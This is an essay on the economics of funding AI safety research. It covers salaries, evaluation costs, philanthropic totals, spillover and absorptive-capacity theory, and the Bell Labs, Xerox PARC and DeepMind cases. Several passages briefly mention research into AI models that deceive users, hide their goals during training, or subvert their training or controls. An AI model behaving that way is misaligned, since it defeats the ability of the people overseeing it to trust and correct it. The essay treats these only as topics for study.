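# How AI Safety Research Is Funded Inside and Outside Profitable Companies

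## What AI safety research costs and who pays for it

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), dangerous-capability testing (finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network) and the study of safeguards against misuse. Some researchers work at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Others work at universities, government institutes and independent organisations. Much of their work has no obvious buyer, so somebody has to pay for it with money earned or given for other reasons.

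### What the research consumes

People who can do AI safety research can usually also get a job at an AI company, and that determines how much they cost to hire. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, gives rough figures for annual pay, from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to about $1 million for an ordinary researcher at a frontier company and over $30 million for the most sought-after. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to a "superstar effect". One researcher's idea can reach nearly a billion users at once, and a company can run only so many large experiments, so two good researchers do not replace one with slightly better judgement. According to Sanders and Schneier's *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (2026), Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

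Few safety researchers will ever receive such an offer, but even the more ordinary pay of a million dollars a year is hard for a nonprofit to match. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, offers "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Paying ten researchers a million dollars each would take $10 million a year. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave that much to AI safety in all of 2025, spread over 27 projects.

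Testing an AI model, unlike training one, used to require little spending on computing power (compute). Costs rose when testers moved from question-and-answer tests to tests of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks one action after another. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the cost of one broad comparison of agents, with nine models and nine tests, at about $40,000 for a single pass. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so careful testers repeat every task, and running each one eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Testers had learned to cut the computation for question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The best savings for agent tests are only a factor of 2 to 3.5. These are mostly tests of general ability, but tests of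 dangerous ability run on the same kind of machinery and have the same costs.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, describes encouraging the organisations it supports to ask for more compute and higher salaries in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a compute budget as a separate entry among its donations. Building safety tests can also involve buying unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of EquiStamp, a company that builds tests of AI models, discusses a request for a harder cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

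Some research also requires access to a model that only its developer has. An outsider who wants to examine an unreleased model has to ask the company, which can refuse. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes got days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection with a capped number of requests, and reach the cap before they can finish a thorough test. Outsiders therefore depend on the company's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said "you have to stay on their good side." A larger grant does not solve this access problem, but a company's own staff largely avoid it, which is a strong practical argument for doing some of the research inside companies.

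### Why the payer keeps so little of the benefit

Suppose a street of twenty houses has no lamp. Running one would cost $50 a year and be worth $10 a year to each household, or $200 in total, so the street would be better off with it. But a household that paid for the lamp alone would spend $50 to get $10 worth of light, while the other nineteen would benefit for free. Each household does best to wait for another to pay, so the street may go without a lamp.

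Economists call the light a public good: one person's use leaves no less of it for others, and the payer cannot easily shut anyone out. The $190 of benefit that goes to the neighbours is a spillover, a benefit to someone who did not pay. Appropriability is the share of the total benefit that the payer can keep, here $10 out of $200, or 5%. A payer who looks only at its own return will fund a project when

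appropriability × total benefit > cost.

At 5%, the benefit has to be more than twenty times the cost before anyone acts alone.

A company that funds safety research cannot keep all the benefits to itself. A team may need a year to discover how to tell when a model is deceiving its user, and a rival can learn the method by reading the paper. All published research can be copied this way, but a problem more particular to safety research is that many of the people it helps are not customers. If a safeguard prevents a model from helping someone spread a disease, most of the people who stay healthy don't buy anything from the company and will never know it protected them. Some findings also cost the company money. Publishing a serious flaw in its own model gives regulators, critics and competitors something to use against it, and shows every other developer where to look for the same flaw.

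Whoever pays for safety research can keep a larger share of the benefits by keeping the results secret, but secrecy reduces the total benefit. In testing, it leads to duplicated spending. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run overlapping tests on the same models, because almost nobody shares detailed results in a form that others can reuse.

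Companies can capture more of the benefit from some safety research than from other safety research, however. A method that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files makes the agent easier to sell, so a company has good reason to pay for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of safety research and became a standard step in making chatbots useful. The economic argument therefore implies that companies will spend too little, from the public's point of view, specifically on safety research whose benefits go largely to others. They may still fund some of that research for other reasons, such as to build absorptive capacity, the ability to use knowledge made elsewhere, which a firm develops by doing research itself.

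### Who pays

AI companies, and in some cases their parent companies, pay for their own safety teams and make some grants to outsiders. Demand for such grants is high. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 1,000 applications to a $2 million programme for research on AI and mental health.

Some donors' wealth is in AI company shares, so the amount they can give rises and falls with the value of the companies that safety researchers study. One such donor is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Other philanthropists made their money elsewhere. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of the money behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The two groups overlap when a philanthropist with an older fortune also holds AI shares.

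Governments pay for university research and run their own institutes. They also pool money with other funders. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, is a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. Customers, which may themselves be AI companies, buy tests, audits and safety software.

### How much they pay

Philanthropy is the part of AI safety funding that outsiders can count best. Manifund, a platform where people publicly post funding proposals, keeps a running digest of AI safety donors. The figures below are from its 1 November 2026 update.

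| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker with money mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments | $30M | $100M |
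| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund that takes no money from major AI companies or their staff | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund of the investor Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
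| Five smaller funders together | Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | about $17M | about $53M |

The columns total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for almost three-quarters of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 one.

Both sums are approximate, and some dollars are counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field and now makes grants itself, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. Manifund warns of this overlap but judges it too small to change the picture, which seems right because one funder is so much larger than the rest.

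A bigger problem is that the estimates are rough. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that covers all of its interests, including animal welfare. For the OpenAI Foundation, Manifund relied mostly on a June 2026 statement that more than $130 million in grants was nearly final, and the Foundation had still not published a list of them by November. Even the total for Coefficient Giving's past spending depends on which grants are counted. Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, while Coefficient Giving itself counts $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its figure of over $1 billion for 2026 is for commitments, some of which it will pay out over several years. Some of the money from all these funders also goes to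 training courses, career changes, policy work and events rather than research.

Funding would still show growth after any plausible correction. An estimate for 2023 put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund's at $4 million. It also included about $11 million for academic research and $32 million for work by AI companies. The total is a little over $120 million, again with some overlap and with a narrower definition of AI safety than Manifund's.

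The $32 million for companies was the weakest of those numbers. It was based on guesses about the size of safety teams at four firms: 5 to 20 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and 5 to 15 at the start-up Conjecture. These headcounts were multiplied by a typical salary, then doubled to cover overheads. The plausible range was $19 million to $54 million.

No comparable total exists for what companies spend internally in 2026, and the available proxies are poor. Olson's opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimates staffing and concludes that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) counts publications to measure the share that concern safety, but its author doubts that this reveals much about companies' real effort. A company that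 does not publish its safety work would score badly.

The gap matters because company budgets are so large. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. One per cent of those commitments would be $8 billion, more than four times everything in the 2026 column, though the commitments presumably run over many years. Nobody outside the company knows what percentage goes to safety research. Deciding what counts as safety research is also hard. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. That may be a very large sum, but it pays for running a safeguard, not for research into better ones.

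### What to ask of a funding arrangement

What researchers can do with a budget depends on more than its size. Funding arrangements can also be compared by how long they last, what they let researchers study, and who can stop them from publishing. The same criteria apply equally to access, since researchers can lose it just as they can lose money.

Arrangements for AI safety research differ widely in length and access. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI for three years, long enough to hire people and begin work that may fail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the research organisation's staff work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay at OpenAI for six people, who may look for signs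 that models subvert their own training or controls, within agreed limits on what they can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers complained the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

Some funders require researchers to share their work openly. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that makes small grants, required recipients in its 2026 round to open-source everything it funded. OpenAI's visiting assessors publish independently, but under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. As one protection against the effect of such limits, Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions under which it worked.

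## Why companies pay for research they cannot sell

Around 1960, the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow both concluded that profit-seeking firms spend too little on research, especially on basic research, which aims to explain how something works without a particular product in view. They reasoned that others can benefit from research without paying for it, as they can from a street lamp. Some firms pay for basic research anyway. Their reasons matter for AI safety because they determine how much research a company will fund without help from a donor or a government.

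### Why firms spend too little

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Nelson stressed that nobody can predict where basic research will lead. Louis Pasteur was studying cholera in chickens when he accidentally gave some of them a weakened strain, and they fell ill but recovered. He later gave the same birds a fresh culture that should have killed them. When they stayed healthy, he began studying why. A poultry company could have sold a vaccine for chickens but would have had no use for the vaccines for people that the same idea made possible.

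Nelson expected basic research mainly from firms with many kinds of product, since a surprising result is more likely to suit one of them. Even these firms may wait decades for a return, and they can rarely patent a fact about nature. Nelson also inferred that society would gain from more research than firms pay for. A firm stops increasing its research spending when an extra dollar would only just earn itself back, even though other people would benefit from that dollar too.

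Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that companies underinvest in research because it is risky, because knowledge is hard to charge for, and because any number of people can use the same knowledge. A firm cannot buy insurance against failed research, because an insurer cannot tell bad luck from lack of effort and a payout for failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large company can partly insure itself by running many small projects.

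Knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for free. Anyone who buys it can pass it on, and employees take it to their next job. Patents help only in part. If a firm discovers that a certain metal resists heat, another inventor may use that discovery without paying for it by testing chemically related metals. The problem is worst for basic research because its results serve mainly as a starting point for other people's research. If the firm does manage to charge, the price deters people who would have benefited. Arrow concluded that an ideal level of research would require money from the government or another body not driven by profit and loss.

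Nelson and Arrow disagreed about how market power affects research. Nelson thought a monopolist was in a better position to fund it, since it could hold on to a finding until a use appeared. Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention, because the new profits partly replace profits it already earns, though he allowed that it might keep a larger share of the benefit.

Nearly fifty years later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of his paper but corrected two of its assumptions. He had assumed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. His own study of the transistor, invented at Bell Labs, changed his mind, and he came to think that most modern science, including computer science, aims at both deep understanding and practical solutions. He had also assumed that scientific findings could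 not be patented, but the courts have since allowed many such patents. Both corrections suggest that firms can capture more of the benefit of basic research than he first supposed. Much AI safety research also combines understanding with practical use. For example, working out why a model deceives its users is also progress towards a better product.

### Rosenberg's reasons for paying anyway

Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, asked why some companies fund basic research despite poor expected returns. Part of his answer, according to AcaWiki's summary, is that an established firm can treat basic research as a very long-term investment because it expects to still exist when the results become useful. Investors in young firms, for example in biotechnology, may also accept a small chance of a very large payoff.

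Companies sometimes fund basic research without intending to. Scientists assigned an applied problem can make a basic discovery while working on it, and some of these discoveries have won Nobel Prizes.

Firms also fund such research because scientists may want to pursue questions that interest them more than they interest their employer. A firm that lets them do so can hire them for less. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that each biology PhD received, so that differences in ability between candidates would not affect the results. Pay was substantially lower in jobs that let scientists choose their own research or encouraged them to publish. Research can also advertise a firm's competence when its main customer is a government. These benefits in recruitment and reputation are part of research's strategic value, meaning its worth to a firm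 apart from direct sales. Strategic value also includes influence over regulation and insurance against being overtaken by competitors.

Companies also do research so that they can use other people's, and this is the reason later economists developed furthest. Published science is free to read, but to use it a firm needs someone who can understand it, judge which parts are sound and see what the firm could do with them. Rosenberg argued that this takes in-house scientists, who will stay in touch with their field only if the firm lets them do research of their own. *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* (Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, 2021) opens with a passage in which he calls basic research "a ticket of admission to an information network".

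A company that does its own research may be able to use an outside discovery before its rivals do. In 1977 Eugene Goldwasser of the University of Chicago published his purification of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, and the science was available to every drug company. Amgen, a biotechnology company, was following developments in genetics closely. Its scientists used Goldwasser's purified samples to identify the relevant genes, and the company secured broad patents on making the hormone. Amgen has sold more than $50 billion worth of the resulting drug, according to *Why Companies Should Prioritize Science*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

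### How leaks can increase research

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the argument about outside science a mathematical form in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). Their equation for the knowledge a firm gains is

z_i = M_i + γ_i(θ Σ M_j + T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z_i | New knowledge that firm i gains |
| M_i | Firm i's own research, measured by what it spends |
| γ_i | Absorptive capacity: the share of available outside knowledge that firm i can use, from 0 to 1 |
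| θ | Spillover rate: the share of each firm's research that leaks out to others, from 0 to 1 |
| Σ M_j | The research of all the other firms in the industry, added together |
| T | Knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories |

The expression in brackets is everything the firm could learn from others, and γ_i is the share it does learn. In the older view of Nelson and Arrow, outside knowledge costs nothing to use, so a firm that did no research would still receive all of it. Cohen and Levinthal instead assumed that γ_i grows with M_i. Research then both produces new findings and lets the firm use more of what others have found.

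To decide how much to spend, the firm compares the cost of one more unit of research with its return. Let v be the profit from each extra unit of knowledge, γ′ the increase in absorptive capacity from one more unit of research, and d the profit the firm loses for each unit of knowledge a rival gains. The return is

v[1 + γ′(θ Σ M_j + T)] − dθ Σ γ_j

The first part is the value of the new finding and of the extra outside knowledge the firm can now use. The second is the damage from rivals who pick up what leaks. A higher spillover rate θ increases both. If v and the other quantities stay the same, more leakage encourages research whenever

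vγ′ Σ M_j > d Σ γ_j

In words, leaks encourage a firm to do research when it gains more by learning from its rivals than it loses by teaching them.

A hypothetical AI company is deciding whether to spend $10 million studying why its models make mistakes. Each $1 million of research produces one unit of knowledge, and the company earns $0.6 million from each unit it can use. Half of all company research leaks, so its four rivals, which produce 100 units in total, make 50 available to it. Universities supply another 50. The company can currently use 20% of these 100 outside units, and the project would raise that to 25%. Each rival can use 20% of whatever leaks from the project, and the company loses $0.5 million for every unit a rival gains.

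| Source of value | Calculation | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales from the project's own findings | 10 units × $0.6M | $6M | $6M |
| Better use of outside research | 5% of 100 units × $0.6M | $3M | $9M |
| Strategic value, such as easier hiring | assumed | $2M | $11M |
| Rivals' gains | 4 rivals × 20% of 5 leaked units × $0.5M | −$2M | $9M |

Counting only sales, the project is worth $6 million, too little to justify funding it. Adding its absorptive and strategic value raises the total to $11 million, which is enough, but subtracting the damage from rivals lowers it to $9 million, which is again too little.

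If the rivals instead sell to different customers, each unit they gain costs the company only $0.2 million. The loss falls to $0.8 million, the project is worth $10.2 million, and the company goes ahead. If nothing leaked between the firms, the company would lose nothing to rivals but could learn only from the universities, so better use of outside research would be worth $1.5 million instead of $3 million. The project would then be worth $9.5 million, which is too little to justify it, so in this case the company does the research only because of the leaks.

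A firm needs its own research more when outside knowledge is hard to learn. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) expected a firm's research to matter most in fields that are complex, move fast, build heavily on earlier findings or produce results that do not address the firm's particular needs. Difficult knowledge also protects the firm, because rivals struggle to use any findings that leak. If anyone could apply a result without special expertise, doing research would not improve a firm's ability to use outside knowledge.

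Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that the equation makes the share of outside knowledge a firm can absorb depend only on its own research, however much its rivals do. The 1989 model also assumes that harder knowledge always makes extra research more useful for learning, which cannot be true once the knowledge is almost impossible to absorb. Leahy and Neary's more general version keeps the central result that costly learning makes a firm's own research more valuable and reduces the benefit to others relative to the benefit to the firm. Others still benefit, though, and Aghion and Jaravel (2015) point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that firms may do more research with spillovers than without them and still do less than would be best for society.

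### What happens in real firms

Cohen and Levinthal tested their ideas on 1,719 business units at 318 American manufacturing firms, using spending data for 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. The managers rated on a seven-point scale how relevant various sciences were to progress in their line of business. Cohen and Levinthal treated basic sciences such as physics as harder to absorb than applied ones such as metallurgy. For each extra point of relevance given to a basic science, business units spent about 0.19 percentage points more of their sales on research. For each extra point given to an applied science, they spent 0.08 points less. Computer science was classed as applied, but its results were more like those of a basic science, which Cohen and Levinthal thought might reflect the field's rapid progress.

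They also found signs that leaks can encourage research. In two of the four broad industries they examined separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where results leaked more. They did not regard this as a direct test of the model, and the result weakened under one of their statistical methods. Across the whole sample, protection from leaks increased research more in industries where a few firms dominated. A few large rivals can take a lot of business from one another, so each has more to lose when its findings get out. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so this result suggests that leaks may discourage them from doing research that rivals could turn into better products.

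Other researchers usually test absorptive capacity by checking whether a firm gains more from rivals' research when it does more of its own. *R&D/Returns Causality* raises a serious objection to this method. If one firm does half of an industry's research, it is not obvious what it could learn from firms that each do 5%. Perhaps some firms are better at research, and therefore both earn more from it and choose to do more. Once the analysis allows for such differences, extra research spending has no statistically significant effect on a firm's ability to benefit from rivals' research. A company that copies a successful competitor's research budget may therefore not get the competitor's results. The objection applies less to Cohen and Levinthal's own test, which compares how research spending varies with the kind of science an industry uses, but that test doesn't measure what firms gain from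 the spending.

*Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2017), later published as *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, provides evidence on the damage from rivals. It matches about 800,000 scientific publications by American companies, from 1980 to 2015, with the patents that cite them. A citation in a patent indicates that the patent's owner used the research, whether that owner is the company that published it or a competitor. Companies produced more research when their own inventors used it and less when rivals did. Both the $6 million gain and the $2 million loss in the example therefore affect what firms decide.

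*A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that basic and applied research fell from 28% of American corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015, with development making up the rest. University research grew over the same period, which in Cohen and Levinthal's model should have given firms more reason to build absorptive capacity. But universities and their start-ups also began to package discoveries in forms that large firms could easily buy and use, so firms needed less research of their own to absorb them. In earlier work, the same three economists concluded that large firms value the patents that science produces but not the scientific capability itself.

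The study of first movers by Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi measures what firms earn from public science. It covers 860,107 patents granted to 4,426 listed American companies between 1980 and 2010, and estimates each patent's value from how the company's share price moved when the patent was granted. Patents that cite scientific papers were worth about 3.8% more than others. Among patents held by the same firm, the premium was about two-thirds smaller, roughly $212,000 on an average patent worth $17.55 million in 1982 prices, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet patents that cite science received about 20% more citations from later patents. Their owners earned little extra even though other inventors found them useful, as Nelson and Arrow would have expected.

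Companies benefited from using research before their competitors did. In fields with few competing firms, a patent that cited science carried a premium of nearly 7%, but the premium disappeared in the most crowded quarter of fields. Competition eroded it half as fast for patents that were the first to cite a particular paper. These patents also had about 6% more independent claims, the statements that define what a patent covers, so they were probably harder to work around. Drugs were an exception. Merck brought the first statin to market in 1987, but a competitor learned from its molecule and made a more potent one, Lipitor.

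Companies that published more research were more likely to be the first to cite a scientific paper in a patent. Doubling a firm's stock of publications was associated with a 13% higher chance that its patent would be first, although the estimate ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the kind of science and the method. This supports Rosenberg's idea of a ticket of admission, but it does not prove that publishing caused the advantage, because entering a promising new field might lead a firm both to publish more and to be first. The study also covers only patented inventions, and AI researchers often gain their lead in other ways. Ashish Arora told Duke University's Fuqua School of Business that early AI researchers had cornered large datasets and computing power, which kept them ahead once the science became public.

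### Which safety research a company can capture

Customers will pay for safety research that improves the product, such as a way to make AI agents ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so v is high for such work. Rivals will also find the method hard to copy if it depends on details of the company's own models.

Interpretability is harder to sell but may have high absorptive value. Universities and nonprofits publish much of the work, which makes T large, and the field is technical and changes quickly. A company without interpretability researchers would struggle to tell which published methods would work on its own models. This justifies a competent team but not necessarily a large one, because a firm can absorb at most all the outside knowledge that exists, and each additional researcher is likely to add less to γ than the one before. If *R&D/Returns Causality* is right, even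 this benefit may depend more on the team's quality than on its spending.

A company benefits least from research that mainly protects outsiders or that addresses dangers from systems nobody has built yet. For example, it has no sales incentive to find out whether a training method used throughout the industry makes models deceptive. It might still investigate for strategic reasons, such as attracting researchers who care about the answer or avoiding a disaster that would ruin it, but the public has much more at stake than the company does.

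Safety research also breaks the assumption in Cohen and Levinthal's model that a firm loses when its rivals learn. If one company's AI agent causes a serious accident, customers may lose trust in all agents and governments may restrict the whole industry. A careful company would then profit from its competitors' safety. It may also want them to adopt any costly safeguard it uses, so that it is not the only company paying for one. Suppose the project in the invented example produces a safety method, and each unit of knowledge a rival gains earns the company $0.5 million instead of costing it that amount. The last row of the table changes from −$2 million to +$2 million, and the project is worth $13 million. Such a company should publish the method and pay for code, documentation and advice that make it easier to copy.

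Clean energy is a close parallel. Aghion and Jaravel discuss the argument that rich countries should develop clean technology and help poorer ones adopt it, since everyone shares the climate. They warn that poorer countries need technical capabilities of their own to adopt it, and that polluting industries may move to wherever the rules are weakest. Safety methods face the same obstacles. A rival that copies a monitoring system such as OpenAI's avoids the cost of inventing it but must still pay for the computing power to run it. If customers do not care whether the safeguard is there, a rival that skips it can charge less and take business from the company that developed it.

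## How a parent company funds a research laboratory

A company that funds research must choose which part of the company pays. Some parent companies charge every operating business a share of its revenue and spend the money centrally. Others pay for the laboratory from head office's budget, or let product teams commission the projects they want. A parent can also have sister companies buy research services from the laboratory, a payment economists call an intra-group fee. The choice affects who can stop a project, which matters for AI safety research because few product teams will ask for it.

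### Bell Labs and the telephone levy

Bell Labs, founded in 1925, was the research arm of AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone system. AT&T controlled local telephone companies across the country and owned Western Electric, which made their equipment. Under a licence contract, each local company paid AT&T a percentage of its revenue in return for research, the use of patents, and technical and financial advice. The rate fell from 4.5% early in the twentieth century to 1.5% by 1929. AT&T spent part of this money on fundamental research at Bell Labs. Western Electric paid separately for the design of products it manufactured, and the government paid for military work.

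Monopoly regulation made the licence fee possible. State regulators set telephone charges high enough to cover a company's reasonable costs plus a return on its capital. The fee counted as a cost, so subscribers paid it through their bills, and they had no rival company to switch to. In a competitive market, a telephone company that funded decades of physics research would have had to charge more than rivals that did not. Regulators could still challenge the fee. In *Smith v. Illinois Bell* (1930), the US Supreme Court required evidence of what the services it covered cost AT&T to provide.

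The levy gave Bell Labs a steady income that no local manager could withdraw. Its physicists invented the transistor in 1947, and a year later its mathematician Claude Shannon published his theory of communication, the basis of digital transmission. AT&T was unusually well placed to use their discoveries because it built the equipment, ran the network and expected to be doing both decades later.

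Bell Labs researchers had secure funding, but it did not protect them from AT&T's commercial interests. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark later found that AT&T had kept it off the market because managers feared people would use the telephone less if someone might record their calls. Safety researchers whose findings could discourage customers from using a product are in a similar position, even if their salaries are secure.

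In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment. A 1956 consent decree settled the case and let AT&T keep Western Electric and Bell Labs. In exchange, AT&T had to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, without royalties and stay out of almost every business except regulated communications. The levy remained, so the laboratory kept its income, but AT&T could no longer build new industries on its discoveries. For example, it licensed Unix, the operating system Bell Labs developed around 1970, to universities at a low price instead of selling it as a product.

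The decree therefore reduced AT&T's ability to profit from its own research and increased the spillovers to everyone else. Watzinger and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that it caused a lasting increase in innovation by other companies that built on Bell's patents. Free patents had this effect only outside telecommunications, not within the industry, where Bell could still shut competitors out of the market.

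A second antitrust settlement separated the local companies from AT&T in 1984 and ended the levy. AT&T then had to fund Bell Labs with revenue from businesses that faced competition. In 1996 it transferred most of the laboratory to a new company, Lucent. Lucent's successor withdrew from basic physics research in 2008.

### Xerox PARC and the central budget

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Head office paid for it with profits from photocopiers, a market in which patents gave Xerox a near-monopoly. Because product divisions did not commission the work, researchers could ignore what those divisions wanted to sell next year. By the mid-1970s they had built a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display, the Ethernet system for connecting computers, and the laser printer.

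The laser printer suited a company that sold copiers, and it earned Xerox far more than PARC cost. The personal computer suited Xerox less well, because its salespeople knew how to lease and service large office machines, and no division had asked for a computer or planned to sell one. Xerox didn't launch a version until 1981, at a price of more than $16,000. Apple engineers visited PARC in 1979, after Apple let Xerox buy $1 million of its shares, and Apple used ideas from the visit in the Macintosh. PARC researchers left to found 3Com, which sold Ethernet equipment, and Adobe, which sold software for describing printed pages.

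Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar, traced 35 companies that came out of Xerox's research centres. Those that went public eventually had a combined stock-market value greater than Xerox's. Xerox might not have earned the same money, since several of these companies succeeded by selling in ways that Xerox would probably not have tried. The public still gained a great deal from PARC.

PARC's difficulty getting its inventions adopted is a more serious warning for AI safety research than its lost profits. A central budget can fund a study that no product team requested, but someone still has to persuade the product team to use the results. A method for detecting deception won't protect anyone if the people who release models find it too slow or expensive to run.

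### Contracts with product teams and the decline of corporate science

A parent company can make research more likely to be used by letting product teams choose and pay for it. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, funded its main laboratory centrally until around 1990, when it moved about two-thirds of the research budget into contracts with its product divisions. A division that has paid for a project usually wants to use the result, but a manager judged on this year's sales has little reason to commission work that may take ten years. An AI product team, for example, would be unlikely to pay for a study of whether future models could hide their goals during training.

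Philips's change was part of a broader retreat. In *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2007. They counted each company's scientific papers and patents and estimated how much investors valued the two kinds of output. Company scientists in a range of industries published less over the period. The stock-market value associated with scientific research also fell, while the value associated with patents remained stable.

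The three economists examined whether companies were publishing fewer papers because they had become more secretive or because science had become less useful for invention, and found that neither explained the decline. The decline appeared to be associated instead with globalisation and with companies narrowing their range of businesses. Narrower companies are less likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery, as Nelson argued in 1959. These associations do not establish how much research any one company would have done if it had stayed broad.

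*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (2021), by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, found that American companies between 1926 and 1940 did more scientific research in fields where American universities were weak. Large companies near the technological frontier did the most, and companies that invested in research tended to produce more novel patents. When universities became stronger after the Second World War, companies had less need to do the science themselves, which helps to explain why corporate research later declined.

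A few companies control most of the computing power and the best AI models, which makes AI today somewhat like the period before the war. These companies therefore have reason to do research that universities cannot do for them, including safety research on unreleased models. The studies suggest that companies might do less of this work in-house if outside researchers gained the same access.

### DeepMind's losses and profits

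DeepMind is the best-documented case in AI, because British law requires even a wholly owned company to file accounts. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for about $600 million, according to the trade publication CFO. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Most of its £265.5 million in revenue in 2019 came from research and development for its owner, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020). Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the shortfall with loans, and in 2019 its Irish subsidiary waived repayment of £1.1 billion in debt and interest.

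CFO quoted Business Insider's judgement that DeepMind was unlikely to make a profit any time soon. DeepMind's next accounts showed its first profit, £43.8 million for 2020. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) reports that revenue had more than tripled to £826 million, while expenses had risen only from £717 million to £780 million. DeepMind's income came from a service agreement with another company in the group. It had not found new customers and sold nothing directly to the public.

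| Year | Turnover | Operating costs | Turnover as a share of costs | Profit or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £266M | £717M | 37% | −£477M |
| 2020 | £826M | £780M | 106% | £44M |
| 2021 | £1,365M | £1,254M | 109% | £102M |
| 2022 | £1,081M | £1,010M | 107% | £61M |
| 2023 | £1,527M | £1,391M | 110% | £113M |
| 2024 | £1,325M | £1,114M | 119% | £174M |

DeepMind does contract research for other Alphabet companies and charges them a fee. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that DeepMind "incorporates a margin in the calculation of its service fees". Tax authorities generally expect related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would, to stop groups from moving profits to wherever taxes are lowest. An outside research contractor would want a profit, so DeepMind includes one in its fee.

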